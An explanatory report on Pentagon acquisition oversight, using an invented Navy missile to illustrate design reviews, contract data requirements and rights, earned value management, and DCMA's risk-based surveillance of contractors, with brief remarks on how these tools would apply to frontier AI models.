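| PDR and CDR | Program manager | Program manager | Instruction 5000.88 (the PDR is also a Milestone B factor) |
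| PDR assessment | Navy | Under secretary for research and engineering | Statute |
| CDR assessment | Navy | Under secretary for research and engineering | DoD policy |
| Independent technical risk assessment | Navy, with an approver outside the program's chain of command | Under secretary for research and engineering | Instruction 5000.88 |

An assessment of a preliminary or critical design review covers both the design and how the review was conducted. The assessors look at whether the right experts took part, whether the program met its entry and exit criteria, and which requests for action are still open. They also judge the schedule, the risks, the baseline and the missile's ability to meet its performance thresholds. The program manager must invite the assessors to the review and give them the program's documents.

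The assessment for the Navy missile is only partly independent. The guidebook makes the Navy's acquisition chief responsible for it, and that official is also, by default, the missile's milestone decision authority. The assessors are outside the program office but work for the person who will make the decision. This may not bias them, since a decision-maker has good reason to want accurate information. But if the acquisition chief has already promised Congress the missile by a certain year, the assessors will probably know, and that could influence their findings.

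An official outside the chain of command approves the independent technical risk assessment, which covers technology, engineering and integration risks, including software, security and manufacturing. The assessment team can use models, test reports and other information in their original form, and can visit the contractor and the test centers. DoD aims to notify the under secretary's office 18 months before the milestone or production decision, or nine months before it requests bids if that is earlier. The team leader shares findings with the program manager as early as possible so the program can fix problems, and the final assessment should be ready for approval at least 30 days before the decision. The milestone decision authority must consider the results but does not have to follow them.

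Section 4252 of *Title 10* of the United States Code lists the PDR assessment among the Milestone B factors but does not specify who conducts it. The CDR assessment is required only by policy, as the Department of Defense's *PDR and CDR Assessments* page shows, so DoD could abolish it without going to Congress.

DoD has changed its CDR reporting by memorandum before. Liang (2011) reported in *Review Tweak* that the acquisition official Frank Kendall ended a requirement for program managers to report on their own CDRs. Instead, DoD's systems engineering office would attend the reviews and write a brief assessment. Kendall presented the change as a way to save effort, but it also took the reporting away from program managers, who had the largest stake in the result.

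The timing of the CDR assessment is another weakness. The official receives the PDR assessment shortly before Milestone B, when refusing approval is straightforward. The CDR comes between Milestones B and C, so its assessment arrives when no approval is due. To act on it, the official must choose to intervene in a program already under way.

### A missile that gains weight

An invented example shows what a review can catch. The Navy missile must weigh no more than 1,500 kg to reach its required range. At the PDR, the program divides 1,410 kg among four subsystems and keeps the other 90 kg in reserve, because designs nearly always gain weight as engineers add cables, brackets and fixes. The systems engineering plan requires a reserve of at least 75 kg at the PDR and 45 kg at the CDR, so the missile has enough in reserve and passes its PDR.

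Two years later, the contractor brings these figures to the CDR:

| Subsystem | Allocation at PDR (kg) | Estimate at CDR (kg) | Growth (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket motor | 760 | 775 | 15 |
| Warhead | 250 | 252 | 2 |
| Airframe | 280 | 300 | 20 |
| Guidance section | 120 | 148 | 28 |
| Total | 1,410 | 1,475 | 65 |
| Margin below 1,500 kg | 90 | 25 | |

The missile is 25 kg under the limit, so the contractor could honestly present it as compliant. But it fails the exit criterion, so the reviewers examine the estimate more closely. They find that the contractor has weighed parts totaling 975 kg and has only calculated the weight of the rest, at 500 kg. On the contractor's earlier missiles, calculated parts came out about 7 percent heavier than predicted. If that happens again, these parts will add 35 kg, and the finished missile will weigh 1,510 kg, which is 10 kg over the limit.

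The chair keeps the CDR open. A smaller warhead would save the weight, but it would also change how much damage the missile can do to a ship, so the contractor cannot make that choice alone. Its engineers propose a lighter guidance housing and rear airframe, which would save 45 kg and bring the calculated weight to 1,430 kg, or 1,465 kg with expected growth. The program manager approves slightly larger allocations for the motor and warhead, whose designs are otherwise sound, and lets the contractor start building both. The airframe and guidance teams return for another review in three months.

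Without the margin criterion, the program might not have found the problem until flight test. The contractor would have weighed the first missile before launch, but everyone might have hoped that a good motor could make up for an extra 10 kg. The missile would then have fallen short after the contractor had bought tooling and built eight test missiles, and the whole program would have had to wait for the fix.

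| Cost (millions of dollars) | Fix after the CDR | Fix after flight test |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work | 5 | 5 |
| Replacement tooling | 0 | 18 |
| Rework of eight missiles | 0 | 12 |
| Two repeat flights | 0 | 20 |
| Delay | 6 (3 months at 2) | 54 (9 months at 6) |
| Total | 11 | 109 |

The reviewers cannot be certain at the CDR that the missile will be too heavy, because the calculated parts may weigh exactly what was predicted. But spending $11 million to avoid a possible loss of $109 million is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is more than about 10 percent. Given the contractor's record, the chance is much higher. The criterion requires the reviewers to make that judgment while the missile is still officially within its weight limit.

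### When the date arrives before the design is ready

Suppose a critical design review (CDR) is due on June 10, but the contractor has finished only 60 percent of the new drawings and the plan requires 80 percent. Under the guidebook, the program should clearly wait. The Defense Acquisition University's *Technical Reviews and Audits* page repeats the guidebook's principle that reviews should follow the completion of key events "as opposed to arbitrary calendar dates".

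Delaying a review is awkward in practice. Specialists have booked the week, and senior officials have told Congress to expect a critical design review by summer. The program manager and systems engineer also agree how much progress the review will count for, so the program looks late on paper until the review takes place.

The program office can still use the week without calling the meeting a CDR. It could complete the review of the motor, whose drawings are ready, and hold a working session on the rest. Government engineers would learn a lot, perhaps more than from a polished presentation a few months later. But the program should not freeze the product baseline on June 10 or release unfinished designs for fabrication. If it starts building before the design is finished to protect the schedule, it may have to scrap finished parts after a late change to the airframe.

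The program manager might instead ask to lower the criterion to 60 percent, which can be reasonable if the missing drawings cover simple parts. But a formal change to the plan goes to an approver outside the program office, who can ask why 60 percent is now enough. The program manager can avoid that question by holding the review on time and quietly ignoring the criterion. The main protection against this is the CDR assessment, because the assessors have to report the status of the entry criteria to the milestone decision authority. They can expose a premature review but cannot cancel it.

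### Reviewing a redesign

When a design changes substantially after a review, the program can hold a "delta" review of the changes instead of repeating the full review. The guidebook mentions a delta-PDR for cases in which the allocated baseline has changed significantly after contract award. This can easily happen because each company competing for the missile may have had a PDR of its own design, and the winner then adjusts its design to the final contract.

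A delta review can miss problems if its scope is too narrow, and a contractor that wants a quick review has a reason to describe a change as local. On the overweight missile, the new, thinner guidance housing may carry heat away less effectively, the lighter rear airframe moves the center of gravity, and both may change how the missile vibrates. The reviewers therefore need to check how the changes affect the interface documents, the failure analysis and the steering software, as well as the two redesigned parts.

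The guidebook sets no threshold for a "significant" change, so the program office has to judge. It can reasonably ask whether the evidence from the first review still applies. If a vibration test used the old housing, its result no longer supports the new design, even if the change looks small on a drawing. A large change after Milestone B may also legally require the program manager to notify the decision authority.

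### Software that is never finished

The CDR is hardest to apply to software that developers write in short cycles. Suppose the missile's software team delivers a tested version every month and plans 20 versions before the flight tests. By the CDR, it has delivered 12. The code that guides the missile in its last seconds is due in version 17, and the team intends to design it after learning from version 16. The full software design is therefore never complete before coding starts.

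Defense engineers have long known about this problem. The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Technical Reviews and Audits for Systems, Equipment and Computer Software* (2009), an Air Force standard for space contracts, covers incremental and evolutionary software development as well as the traditional sequence. It adds a separate review of software requirements and architecture. Under Instruction 5000.88, program managers should consider developing software in repeated cycles, but they must still include software in the technical reviews.

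The architecture, the hardware interfaces and the limits on processor time and memory still need to be stable by the PDR, because the hardware teams depend on them. According to the guidebook, the program should also have decided by then which functions belong to which increment. At the CDR, reviewers can examine the 12 existing versions and check that the plan for the other eight fits the schedule and staff. They cannot confirm the design of the final guidance code, so the chair should record that part as open.

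The program then needs a later point at which someone can withhold approval. One candidate is the test readiness review. The Defense Acquisition University's *Technical Reviews and Risk Assessments* page says that in this review the program verifies that the system is ready to enter a test. The exit criteria for version 17 might require 10,000 simulated attacks with no shot at a civilian ship, and no unresolved serious defects. The Navy would not launch a missile with that version until it passed. The program could also move the final guidance code to version 6, so that the riskiest software exists before the critical design review.

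Instruction 5000.88 suggests a read-only portal where the program office, the service's acquisition chief and headquarters staff can check software metrics directly between reviews. They would see a growing backlog of defects within days instead of waiting a year for a CDR. But unless someone decides in advance what metric values would stop the next test, officials may see defects accumulate while the work continues.

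A frontier AI model in training is more like this software than like the airframe. Its developer changes it continuously, and no set of drawings describes what it will be able to do. The drawing count would therefore be useless to a government reviewing such a model, but a test with a threshold set beforehand could still work.

### Is it all just slides?

Critics of design reviews describe a meeting in which the contractor shows several hundred slides of its own choosing over three days to a room full of people. The few government engineers who could find a flaw in an analysis see a one-page summary of it, and the schedule leaves ten minutes for questions. Nearly everyone present, including the chair, wants the program to continue. The review ends with a long list of minor action items and a declaration of success.

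Quantified entry criteria are the best reply to the concern that a contractor can sway reviewers through its presentation, because they move most of the checking to before the meeting. If the contractor must deliver 80 percent of the new drawings and a weight estimate for each part, the government can check both in advance. A presenter can make a 25 kg margin sound comfortable but cannot raise it to 45 kg. Access to the contractor's digital models helps further, because reviewers no longer depend on what the contractor chooses to show them.

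This reply works only if the program writes numbers into its criteria. The guidebook calls for "quantifiable review criteria", but its suggested PDR list has no numerical threshold and its CDR list has only one, which requires the program to finish 100 percent of the drawings, specifications and instructions for critical items. The 75 to 90 percent rule appears separately as a general guide. Many of the other criteria, such as whether risks are "at an acceptable level" or the program is "properly staffed", require judgment, so a persuasive presentation can satisfy them.

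The program can fill the gap with the technical performance measures that Instruction 5000.88 requires in the systems engineering plan. The plan must also include the expected improvement in each measure as the design matures. The missile's weight margin is one such measure, and the program could set similar ones for range, processor load and software defects. It can then make the value expected at each review an entry or exit criterion for that review.

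A contractor that needs to finish 80 percent of the drawings will tend to finish the easy ones first, and numerical thresholds cannot cover a danger that nobody thought to measure. The program therefore needs both fixed thresholds and skilled engineers with enough time to read the underlying analysis. The thresholds help most when there is pressure to carry on, because the chair must either hold the program to them or visibly set them aside. Finding unexpected flaws depends on the engineers and on whether the program has obtained the data they need under the contract.

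## Data the contractor must deliver

The program office can see only the data that it has ordered under the contract or that the contract gives it a right to inspect. If it orders only a summary of the missile's vibration tests, for example, the contractor can deliver the summary and withhold the underlying measurements.

The standard clauses on data rights only determine what the government may do with data after receiving it. They don't require a company to deliver the data, though contracting officers often believed they did, according to Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data*, a law firm's account of the current policy. DoD tried to clear up the confusion in November 2025, when it replaced a 1993 manual with *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data*. Much of the new manual is advice about what officials "should" do, so a program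 that orders too little data may not break any rule.

### How a request becomes an obligation

The process starts inside the government with a data call. At least six months before the Navy invites bids for the missile, the program's data manager asks each office involved what data it will need. Test engineers might ask for software results, and maintenance planners for repair manuals. Each office has to explain why the program needs the item and why the contractor must deliver it, and say whether it duplicates something else. An office that wants the power to approve a document must also explain why reading it would not be enough.

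A data requirements review board then examines the requests. The people who wrote the requests defend them, and the board can remove items or ask why something is missing. DoD wants programs to buy the least data that meets their needs, and it warns program managers against ordering everything "just in case". Each military service decides when a program needs a board. If there is no board, the data manager reviews the requests alone.

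Three documents turn the surviving requests into obligations:

- The statement of work describes the task, such as testing each version of the guidance software.
- The data item description sets the content and format of one type of document, such as a software test report. DoD keeps approved descriptions in a database that any program can use.
- The contract data requirements list (CDRL) orders the document and gives its due dates, recipients and approval terms. Officials fill it in on a form called DD Form 1423.

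If the statement of work requires a test but the contract data requirements list (CDRL) leaves out the report, the contractor runs the test and keeps the results. *215.470 Estimated data prices* (2025), a section of DoD's procurement regulation (DFARS), requires the contracting officer to include the CDRL form in the request for bids whenever the contract will require data. Bidders can then price each data item while they are still competing.

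DoD encourages programs to consider ordering source code, test results and a list of third-party components along with the finished code. If the missile's seeker uses machine learning, DoD also suggests ordering the model's architecture, training parameters and performance metrics, and records of how the company trained and tested it. DoD can therefore already order training records, but only from companies it has a contract with.

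### A sample entry

Suppose the Navy wants a test report on each monthly version of the missile's software. The program office might fill in the main blocks of the form like this:

| Block | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Item number | A012 | Item 12 in Exhibit A of the contract |
| 2. Title | Software Test Report (STR) | Same title as the data item description |
| 4. Authority | DI-IPSC-81440A | The data item description the contractor must follow |
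| 5. Contract reference | Statement of work, paragraph 3.6.4 | The task that produces the results |
| 6. Requiring office | Program office, software engineering | The office that recommends accepting or rejecting the report |
| 7. Inspection and acceptance | DD | The government does both at the destination, not at the contractor's plant |
| 8. Approval code | A | The contractor needs written approval of a draft before distributing the final report |
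| 9. Distribution statement | D | Only DoD and its US contractors may receive the report |
| 10. Frequency | ASREQ | "As required", with the trigger in Block 16 |
| 12. First due date | 45DATC | 45 days after test completion |
| 13. Later due dates | 45DATC | The same interval for each later version |
| 14. Distribution | Program office, Navy operational testers, DCMA office at the plant | One draft and one final copy each |
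| 15. Total | 3 drafts, 3 final copies | The sum of Block 14 |
| 16. Remarks | Report after formal testing of each version. Draft due in 15 days, government answer within 15 more, final report 15 days later. Contractor's format acceptable. | Details that do not fit elsewhere |
| 18. Estimated price | Left for the bidder | The extra cost of supplying the report |

Block 4 cites an old document as its authority. SE Goldmine's *Software Test Report (STR)* (1999) describes the report as a record of qualification testing and leaves choices such as electronic format to the CDRL. DoD last confirmed the description in September 2021, according to Document Center's *DI-IPSC-81440 Software Test Report (STR)* (1999).

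Officials can use Block 16 to remove unneeded parts of a data item description, but not to add to it. Suppose the Navy wants a full recording of each of the 10,000 simulated attacks on version 17, and the standard description does not require one. The program office would have to write a one-time description and order the recordings as a separate item. If officials notice the omission only after the contract is awarded, they have to negotiate a contract change.

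The final report on version 17 arrives 45 days after the test, when the team has probably finished version 18. If the test readiness review takes place on day 20, the reviewers will have only a draft that the government has not yet approved. The program can move the review, shorten the intervals or arrange to see the results directly. The government also has a deadline, and must notify the contractor if it needs longer than its 15 days.

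The price in Block 18 covers only what the report adds to the contractor's costs. For example, if the contractor would run $2 million of tests anyway and spends another $30,000 writing and delivering the reports, the price in Block 18 is $30,000.

When a report arrives, the data manager logs it and checks its date and markings. The requiring office compares the content with the contract, and the contracting officer notifies the contractor of acceptance or rejection. Accepting a report is not a judgment of the software's quality. If version 17 fires at civilian ships in 400 of the simulated attacks and the report records this accurately, the Navy should accept the report but refuse to launch the missile.

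### Delivery, access and permission to use

Delivery gives the government a copy of the data. Access lets government engineers look at the data on the contractor's system, perhaps through a remote login. A license determines what the government may do with the data, including whether it may show it to anyone else. A program can have one of these without the others, but DoD says license rights "are of little value" until the contractor delivers the data they cover.

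Access to data on the contractor's system is often cheaper than delivery of a copy, and it lets engineers work in the original design model instead of a converted version that has lost some of its functions. But the contractor controls the system, and access usually ends with the contract. The contractor can also change a file between visits, so an investigator who wants to know what the contractor knew on a particular date needs a copy from that date.

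DoD has a compromise, sometimes called constructive delivery, in which the contractor places the data in a part of its own repository that the government controls. The contractor can no longer add, remove or alter anything there, and officials inspect and accept the data as they would any other delivery. DoD must still pay for the storage and decide where the data will go when the contract ends.

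A program office that cannot yet tell what data it will need has other options. DoD's first preference is a priced option, which fixes the price of the data during the competition and lets the Navy decide later whether to buy. Its second is escrow, in which the Navy can obtain the data only after an agreed event, such as the company going out of business. A deferred ordering clause lets the Navy order any data the contractor generated under the contract, and the Navy pays only for converting, copying and delivering it. The Navy can place these orders until three years after it accepts the last hardware or the contract ends, whichever is later. It can also order a data accession list, an index of the contractor's internal documents from the work, to see what it could ask for.

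### Who may use the data

The contractor normally owns the data and gives the government a license. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, an order that contracting officers have had to follow since February 1, 2026, keeps the long-standing test for how broad that license is. The test mostly depends on who paid to develop the part or software:

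| License | Usual source of funds | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government only | Use the data for any purpose and share it with anyone |
| Government purpose rights | Government and company | Use it freely inside government, and share it outside for government purposes, including competitive purchasing but not commercial use. After a period, normally five years, the rights become unlimited |
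| Limited rights (technical data) | Company only | Use it inside government, but not for manufacture. Sharing outside needs the company's permission, with exceptions such as emergency repairs |
| Restricted rights (software) | Company only | Run the program on one computer at a time, make backups and modify it. Contractors may see it only for certain tasks, such as fixing faults |

Officials apply the test to the smallest practical part, so one missile can involve all four licenses. The Navy might have unlimited rights in the seeker design it paid for and limited rights in a motor that the company developed for an earlier missile. A company's spending counts as private even if it charges the work to overhead, some of which DoD may reimburse.

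The government gets unlimited rights to some data no matter who paid for development. This includes most of the information needed to operate and maintain a product, as well as data from any test that the contract specified as part of the work. The Navy can therefore share the software test report with an outside expert, subject to security and export rules, even if the contractor wrote the guidance code with its own money. The Navy would still have only restricted rights to the code itself.

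Before the award, the company must list the restrictions it claims. It must also mark the data accordingly and justify the claims if asked. The government can usually challenge a claim for up to six years after delivery or final payment, whichever is later. Apart from standard exceptions, officials may not require a company to give up its rights in privately developed software to win a contract.

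Companies get more protection for commercial products. DoD receives roughly the equivalent of limited rights in most of the technical data for these products, and must presume that the company paid for development unless DoD can show otherwise. It normally gets commercial software under the same license as the public. A frontier AI model built with private money and sold to ordinary customers would count as commercial, so buying it would give DoD very little right to examine how the company made it.

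### What missing data did to the F-35

When DoD chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, it expected the company to support the aircraft throughout its life, so it did not secure much of the technical data others would need to maintain it. The military services later wanted to do more repairs themselves. In September 2023, GAO reported that F-35s had been able to perform at least one of their missions only about 55 percent of the time that March, well below the program's goals. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair.

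GAO blamed the shortfall on several problems, including delays in setting up repair depots, poor training and a lack of technical data, so nobody can say how much the lack of data alone contributed. But DoD had lost bargaining power because it already owned hundreds of aircraft that only one company fully understood. Frank Kendall, by then Secretary of the Air Force, called the original arrangement "acquisition malpractice" in May 2023 and said the service would secure the rights it needed for its next fighter.

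### Earned value

Program offices also order data on cost and progress. The main method is earned value management, which compares three figures. Planned value is the budget for the work the contractor should have finished by a given date. Earned value is the budget for the work it has finished, and actual cost is what it spent on that work.

Suppose the contractor has a budget of $96 million to build eight test missiles, or $12 million each. By June 30 it should have finished five, but it has finished four and spent $60 million. For simplicity, only finished missiles count.

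- Planned value is 5 × $12 million = $60 million.
- Earned value is 4 × $12 million = $48 million.
- Actual cost is $60 million.

Earned value shows that the contractor is $12 million behind schedule (48 − 60) and $12 million over cost (48 − 60). Comparing only spending with the plan would miss both problems, because each figure is $60 million. The contractor has completed 80 cents' worth of work for each dollar spent. If that continues, all eight missiles will cost $96 million ÷ 0.8 = $120 million.

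The method cannot measure the quality of the work. The four finished missiles would still have an earned value of $48 million if their motor casings cracked in the cold. The figures also come from the contractor's own management system, so the government has to check that the system is sound. The government gets access to the underlying records, and it reviews the plan with the contractor within 180 days of the award.

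DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34* raised the thresholds for earned value on February 1, 2026:

| Contract | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Cost or incentive, $100 million or more | The contractor needs a system that the government has found compliant with the industry standard, EIA-748 |
| Cost or incentive, $50 million to $100 million | The system must follow the standard, but the government makes no formal finding |
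| Cost or incentive, under $50 million | Optional |
| Firm-fixed-price, any value | Discouraged, and the program office needs a waiver to use it |
| Mainly for software | Exempt |

In May, the published regulation, DFARS's *234.201 Policy* (2026), still listed the old thresholds of $20 million and $50 million. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that DoD is changing its practice first and will finalize the regulation later through formal rulemaking.

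Earned value will probably cover less development work as programs shift toward fixed-price contracts and the software pathway. A program office that gives it up loses an early sign that a contractor is in trouble.

### When data is late or wrong

If the software test report is late, the data manager tells the contracting officer, who can withhold payment for lack of progress. If it arrives on time but omits the failed tests, the contracting officer rejects it in writing and explains what the contractor must fix. The contractor must then correct or replace the report. If correction is impractical or not in the government's interest, the two sides can agree on a lower price.

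The strongest remedy is a clause that lets the government withhold up to 10 percent of the contract price while technical data remains defective. On an $860 million contract, that could be $86 million. The contracting officer is supposed to consider the value and importance of the data when setting the amount, but the possible withholding is still large enough to make a senior manager pay attention to a document that cost $30,000 to write.

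Earned value has a separate remedy. If the contracting officer finds a serious weakness in the contractor's earned value system, the contractor has 30 days to respond. If the weakness remains, the contractor then has 45 days to fix it or submit an acceptable plan for fixing it. The contracting officer must disapprove the system if the weakness concerns any of 16 high-risk guidelines. The officer can then withhold payments if the contract has the necessary clause.

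None of these remedies applies to data that nobody ordered. The program office can still order the data if the contract includes the deferred ordering clause and the time limit has not passed. Otherwise it has to negotiate for the data.

### Is the data worth the trouble?

Companies complain that DoD's demands cost too much and expose their trade secrets. PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Reviews Technical Data Rights Paperwork* puts the burden of the data-rights rules at 703,325 hours a year across 46,534 respondents. That is only about 15 hours each, but it covers work such as marking data and justifying restrictions, not preparing the drawings and reports. The average is also a poor guide to the burden on a software company that has never sold to DoD and would need lawyers to work out what it might be giving away.

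Congress has accepted part of the complaint. JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* reports that section 1826 of the latest defense authorization act exempts "nontraditional" contractors from DoD's rules on certified cost data and business systems, including earned value. A company qualifies if none of its DoD work in the past year was subject to the full federal cost accounting standards. This removes a barrier, since few commercial firms keep their accounts the way DoD wants. The exemptions concern costs and management systems, so the Navy could still order a software test report from such a company.

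The case for buying data is weakest when the need is uncertain. Suppose the full repair data for the missile's guidance section costs $20 million and would save the Navy $3 million a year for 20 years, or $60 million in total, if it ever wanted to use another repair company. The data is worth buying if the chance of the Navy wanting another company is above one in three. A priced option to buy the data later is better if the option costs little, because the Navy can see how the original contractor behaves before deciding.

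Test evidence is usually much better value for the government than rights to the design. The contractor has already paid to produce it, and the government needs it to make decisions that are expensive to reverse. Companies also find it easier to hand over, because they have most to lose when the government can give their designs to a competitor. Officials who only want to know whether a product is safe do not need that right. They need to see the test results in enough detail to check them, and to keep a copy that the company cannot change.

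## Government staff who monitor the contractor's work

The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) sends government staff into contractors' plants to check the work while it is going on, including things that a delivered test report does not show. The report gives the Navy the result that the contractor recorded, but not whether the technician calibrated the sensors or whether the contractor follows the same procedure when nobody has ordered a report.

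### A separate agency

DCMA has its own director and chain of command. Its staff include engineers, software and quality specialists, and analysts of cost and schedule data. They work in contract management offices, which report to larger operational units and then to headquarters. After the Navy's own contracting officer awards a contract, an administrative contracting officer manages it and decides whether to penalize the contractor.

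The Navy missile's program manager does not supervise any of these people. DCMA serves the program office, which it calls its "customer", but does not report to it.

DCMA's authority comes from section 42.302 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide purchasing rules. *Surveillance: Engineering* (DCMA, 2025) explains that, under this section, the agency assesses whether the contractor is meeting the contract's terms on schedule, cost and technical performance. It also monitors the contractor's engineering work and management systems. The Navy's contracting officer can withhold particular tasks from DCMA. For example, the Navy might review proposed design changes itself, but a DCMA engineer would still decide whether the contractor's overall system for controlling changes needs checking.

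The government has since rewritten this part of the regulation. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 42* (2026) has required defense contracting officers to use the new text since March 16, 2026. The new text, *FAR Overhaul*, still has a section 42.302 on contract administration functions. DCMA's current manuals, written nine months earlier, cite paragraph numbers from the old text, so those numbers may no longer match.

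DCMA specialists share their results with the program office in written reports. They also attend meetings of a program support team and contribute to assessments of the whole program. This gives the program office a source of information about the plant other than the contractor. However, DCMA does not count time spent on meetings and program assessments as surveillance, so this work leaves specialists less time for inspections.

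### From a contract requirement to a check

DCMA calls its planned checks surveillance. In June 2025, it replaced its rules with a general manual and separate volumes for each specialty. DCMA's *Agency updates surveillance manual* (2024) had described the coming version as emphasizing a risk-based approach. Specialists should spend most of their time where a failure is likely or would do serious harm, and may leave low-risk work alone.

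DCMA (2025) sets out the common procedure in the general volume, *Surveillance*. A specialist first reads the contract and identifies its key requirements, such as controlling changes to the design. The specialist then finds the contractor's process for meeting each one and gives that process two ratings from 1 to 5.

Consequence measures how badly a process failure would affect cost, schedule or technical performance. A rating of 1 means little or no effect. A rating of 5 might mean that the missile could not reach its required range, or that someone could die. Likelihood measures how probable a failure is, based on the contractor's record, the difficulty of the process and the experience of the people doing it. Layoffs in the past year, new managers and untrained staff all raise the likelihood rating toward 5.

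DCMA's database combines the two ratings into a score from 1 to 25:

| Likelihood | Consequence 1 | Consequence 2 | Consequence 3 | Consequence 4 | Consequence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11, low | 16, moderate | 20, high | 23, high | 25, high |
| 4 | 7, low | 12, moderate | 17, moderate | 21, high | 24, high |
| 3 | 4, low | 8, low | 13, moderate | 18, moderate | 22, high |
| 2 | 2, low | 5, low | 9, low | 14, moderate | 19, moderate |
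| 1 | 1, low | 3, low | 6, low | 10, low | 15, moderate |

The score is a ranking, not the product of the two ratings, and it gives more weight to consequence. A process that is almost certain to fail but would do no real harm scores 11, which is low, while an unlikely failure with the worst consequences scores 15, which is moderate.

The specialist uses the score to decide how often to check the process and how many hours to set aside. DCMA suggests engineers check high-risk processes monthly or quarterly and moderate ones quarterly or twice a year. The specialist should record the result of each check as satisfactory or unsatisfactory within 30 days, and must state whether the risk has changed. Specialists must review the data on every process in the plan at least once a year, including low-risk processes that nobody has visited.

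### Three processes and too few hours

Suppose a DCMA engineer has 360 hours this year for the Navy missile and identifies three processes that need checking. The contractor has twice let the temperature drift during cold tests, so she rates its environmental testing as high risk. It has a good record of controlling design changes, although a mistake there could have serious consequences. It has also just adopted a system for tracing each requirement to the test that verifies it, and she has no data on how well the system works.

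Engineers who have no data must rate both likelihood and consequence as 3, which gives a score of 13. DCMA recommends noting that the risk "is unknown and rated as moderate", and requires engineers to revisit the rating after the first check.

| Process | Likelihood | Consequence | Score | Checks needed | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental testing | 4 | 5 | 24, high | 12 of 20 hours | 240 |
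| Control of design changes | 2 | 4 | 14, moderate | 4 of 40 hours | 160 |
| Tracing requirements to tests | 3 | 3 | 13, moderate | 2 of 40 hours | 80 |
| Total | | | | | 480 |

She is 120 hours short. DCMA tells engineers to give hours to high-risk processes before moderate ones, and to log any need they cannot meet as "unallocated hours". Environmental testing therefore gets its 240 hours, and she has two reasonable ways to use the other 120:

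| Process | Hours if she follows the scores strictly | Hours if she leaves time for the unknown process |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental testing | 240 | 240 |
| Control of design changes | 120 | 80 |
| Tracing requirements to tests | 0 | 40 |
| Unallocated | 120 | 120 |

The second plan is better because she gives up one check of a process with a good record to learn about one that nobody has examined. It also fits the general volume, in which DCMA tells staff to check an unknown process as soon as practicable. Under the first plan, the new tracing system could keep its score of 13 all year because nobody had looked at it.

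Suppose she makes the check and finds that 30 of the missile's 200 main requirements have no matching test. She raises both ratings to 4, which gives a score of 21, or high. She now wants four checks a year instead of two, which raises the total need to 560 hours and the shortage from 120 hours to 200. Finding the problem has made her plan look worse, so a supervisor who judged engineers by their unallocated hours would discourage them from looking for problems.

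The record of unmet need is still useful because supervisors report shortages up the chain of command, and headquarters is supposed to use the combined figures in its budget decisions. But the reporting chain that DCMA sets out is internal to the agency. A Navy program manager who hears of no problems with requirement tracing may not know that DCMA never had time to check it.

The default rating is also open to question. A likelihood of 3 is a sensible placeholder when a contractor has no record, but an engineer can usually judge the consequence of a failure from the contract before visiting the plant. DCMA's quality specialists already rate consequence this way. *Surveillance: Quality Assurance* (DCMA, 2025) classifies missiles as critical safety items, which always have a consequence of 5. With the general default of 3 for likelihood, an unexamined manufacturing process on the missile scores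 22, or high, while an unexamined engineering process on the same missile would score 13 under the engineers' rule.

### Process, progress and product

DCMA's checks of development work fall into three main categories:

- A process evaluation asks whether the contractor has a sound way of doing something, whether its staff follow it, and whether it produces acceptable results. For the missile's cold tests, a specialist might examine the written procedure, the technicians' training records, the calibration of the thermometers and the results of past tests.
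- A progress evaluation compares the work done with the work due. Engineers typically carry one out only to check the entry and exit criteria of a preliminary design review, critical design review or similar event. Before the missile's critical design review, a DCMA engineer might count the finished drawings to see whether the contractor has really reached 80 percent.
- An evaluation of a delivered product asks whether one item conforms to the contract. The item might be a rocket motor, a version of the software or a test report that the contract's data list requires.

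DCMA prefers process evaluations because they can prevent faults. If a specialist finds that the contractor stores its motor adhesive at the wrong temperature, the contractor can correct the temperature before it builds any motors. Inspecting a finished motor may reveal a bad joint, but by then the contractor has to repair or scrap the motor, and may have built several more with the same fault.

A process evaluation checks whether the contractor followed the required process, without repeating the engineering. Suppose the contractor must have a second engineer approve each vibration analysis. A DCMA engineer can confirm that the second engineer was qualified, used the current procedure and signed before the design went to the shop. But if both of the contractor's engineers assumed that the guidance section weighed 120 kg when it weighed 148 kg, the analysis would be wrong even though they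 followed the process. Somebody would have to redo the analysis, or compare its inputs with the latest weights, to find the error.

DCMA's engineers have techniques that come closer to this. For example, they can compare related data from two sources, and the weights in the vibration analysis would be a good candidate. But the agency does not have the hours to routinely rebuild a contractor's calculations. The design reviews and the independent technical risk assessment are better places for that work.

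The government also monitors the contractor's process much less when it buys a commercial product. It relies on the contractor's own quality system in place of most government inspection before acceptance. DCMA typically checks only that the right item has arrived, in the right quantity and in good condition, unless the contract gives the government further rights.

### Why DCMA seldom watches a whole test

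DCMA defines "witness" as watching an entire event to confirm that it took place and followed the requirements. It calls this "very labor-intensive" and does not include it among the techniques it prefers for engineers. The program office can still require it, and an engineer can choose it when the risk is high.

Witnessing a three-day cold test would take at least 24 hours of an engineer's time, more than a monthly check takes in the example, and she might spend most of it watching a thermometer. She could probably learn nearly as much by checking the calibration record, arriving unannounced for an hour, and comparing the automatic temperature log with the final report. DCMA tells quality specialists to propose an alternative if the program office asks for staff to witness a long or automated test.

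However, records contain only what someone chose to write down. A technician may restart a test after a failure and log only the second attempt, but an observer in the room would see the restart. Witnessing is therefore worthwhile for a few tests that the program cannot easily repeat, or where the contractor has a strong reason to hide a failure. The program office should name those tests in advance so that the contractor has to tell DCMA when they will happen.

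DCMA can also set hold points, which are steps in manufacturing where a specialist must carry out a check. A hold point before the contractor seals the guidance section would let a specialist inspect the wiring while it is still visible. DCMA tells its staff to avoid delaying the contractor's work, so a long list of hold points would be hard to justify.

### Software

Inspectors have less to look at on the factory floor when the product is software, but software developers leave detailed records. *Surveillance: Software* (DCMA, 2025) lists the processes that specialists should consider, from planning and requirements through design, coding, integration and formal qualification testing to delivery. Specialists can also examine cybersecurity requirements, the contractor's metrics and the short development cycles known as agile.

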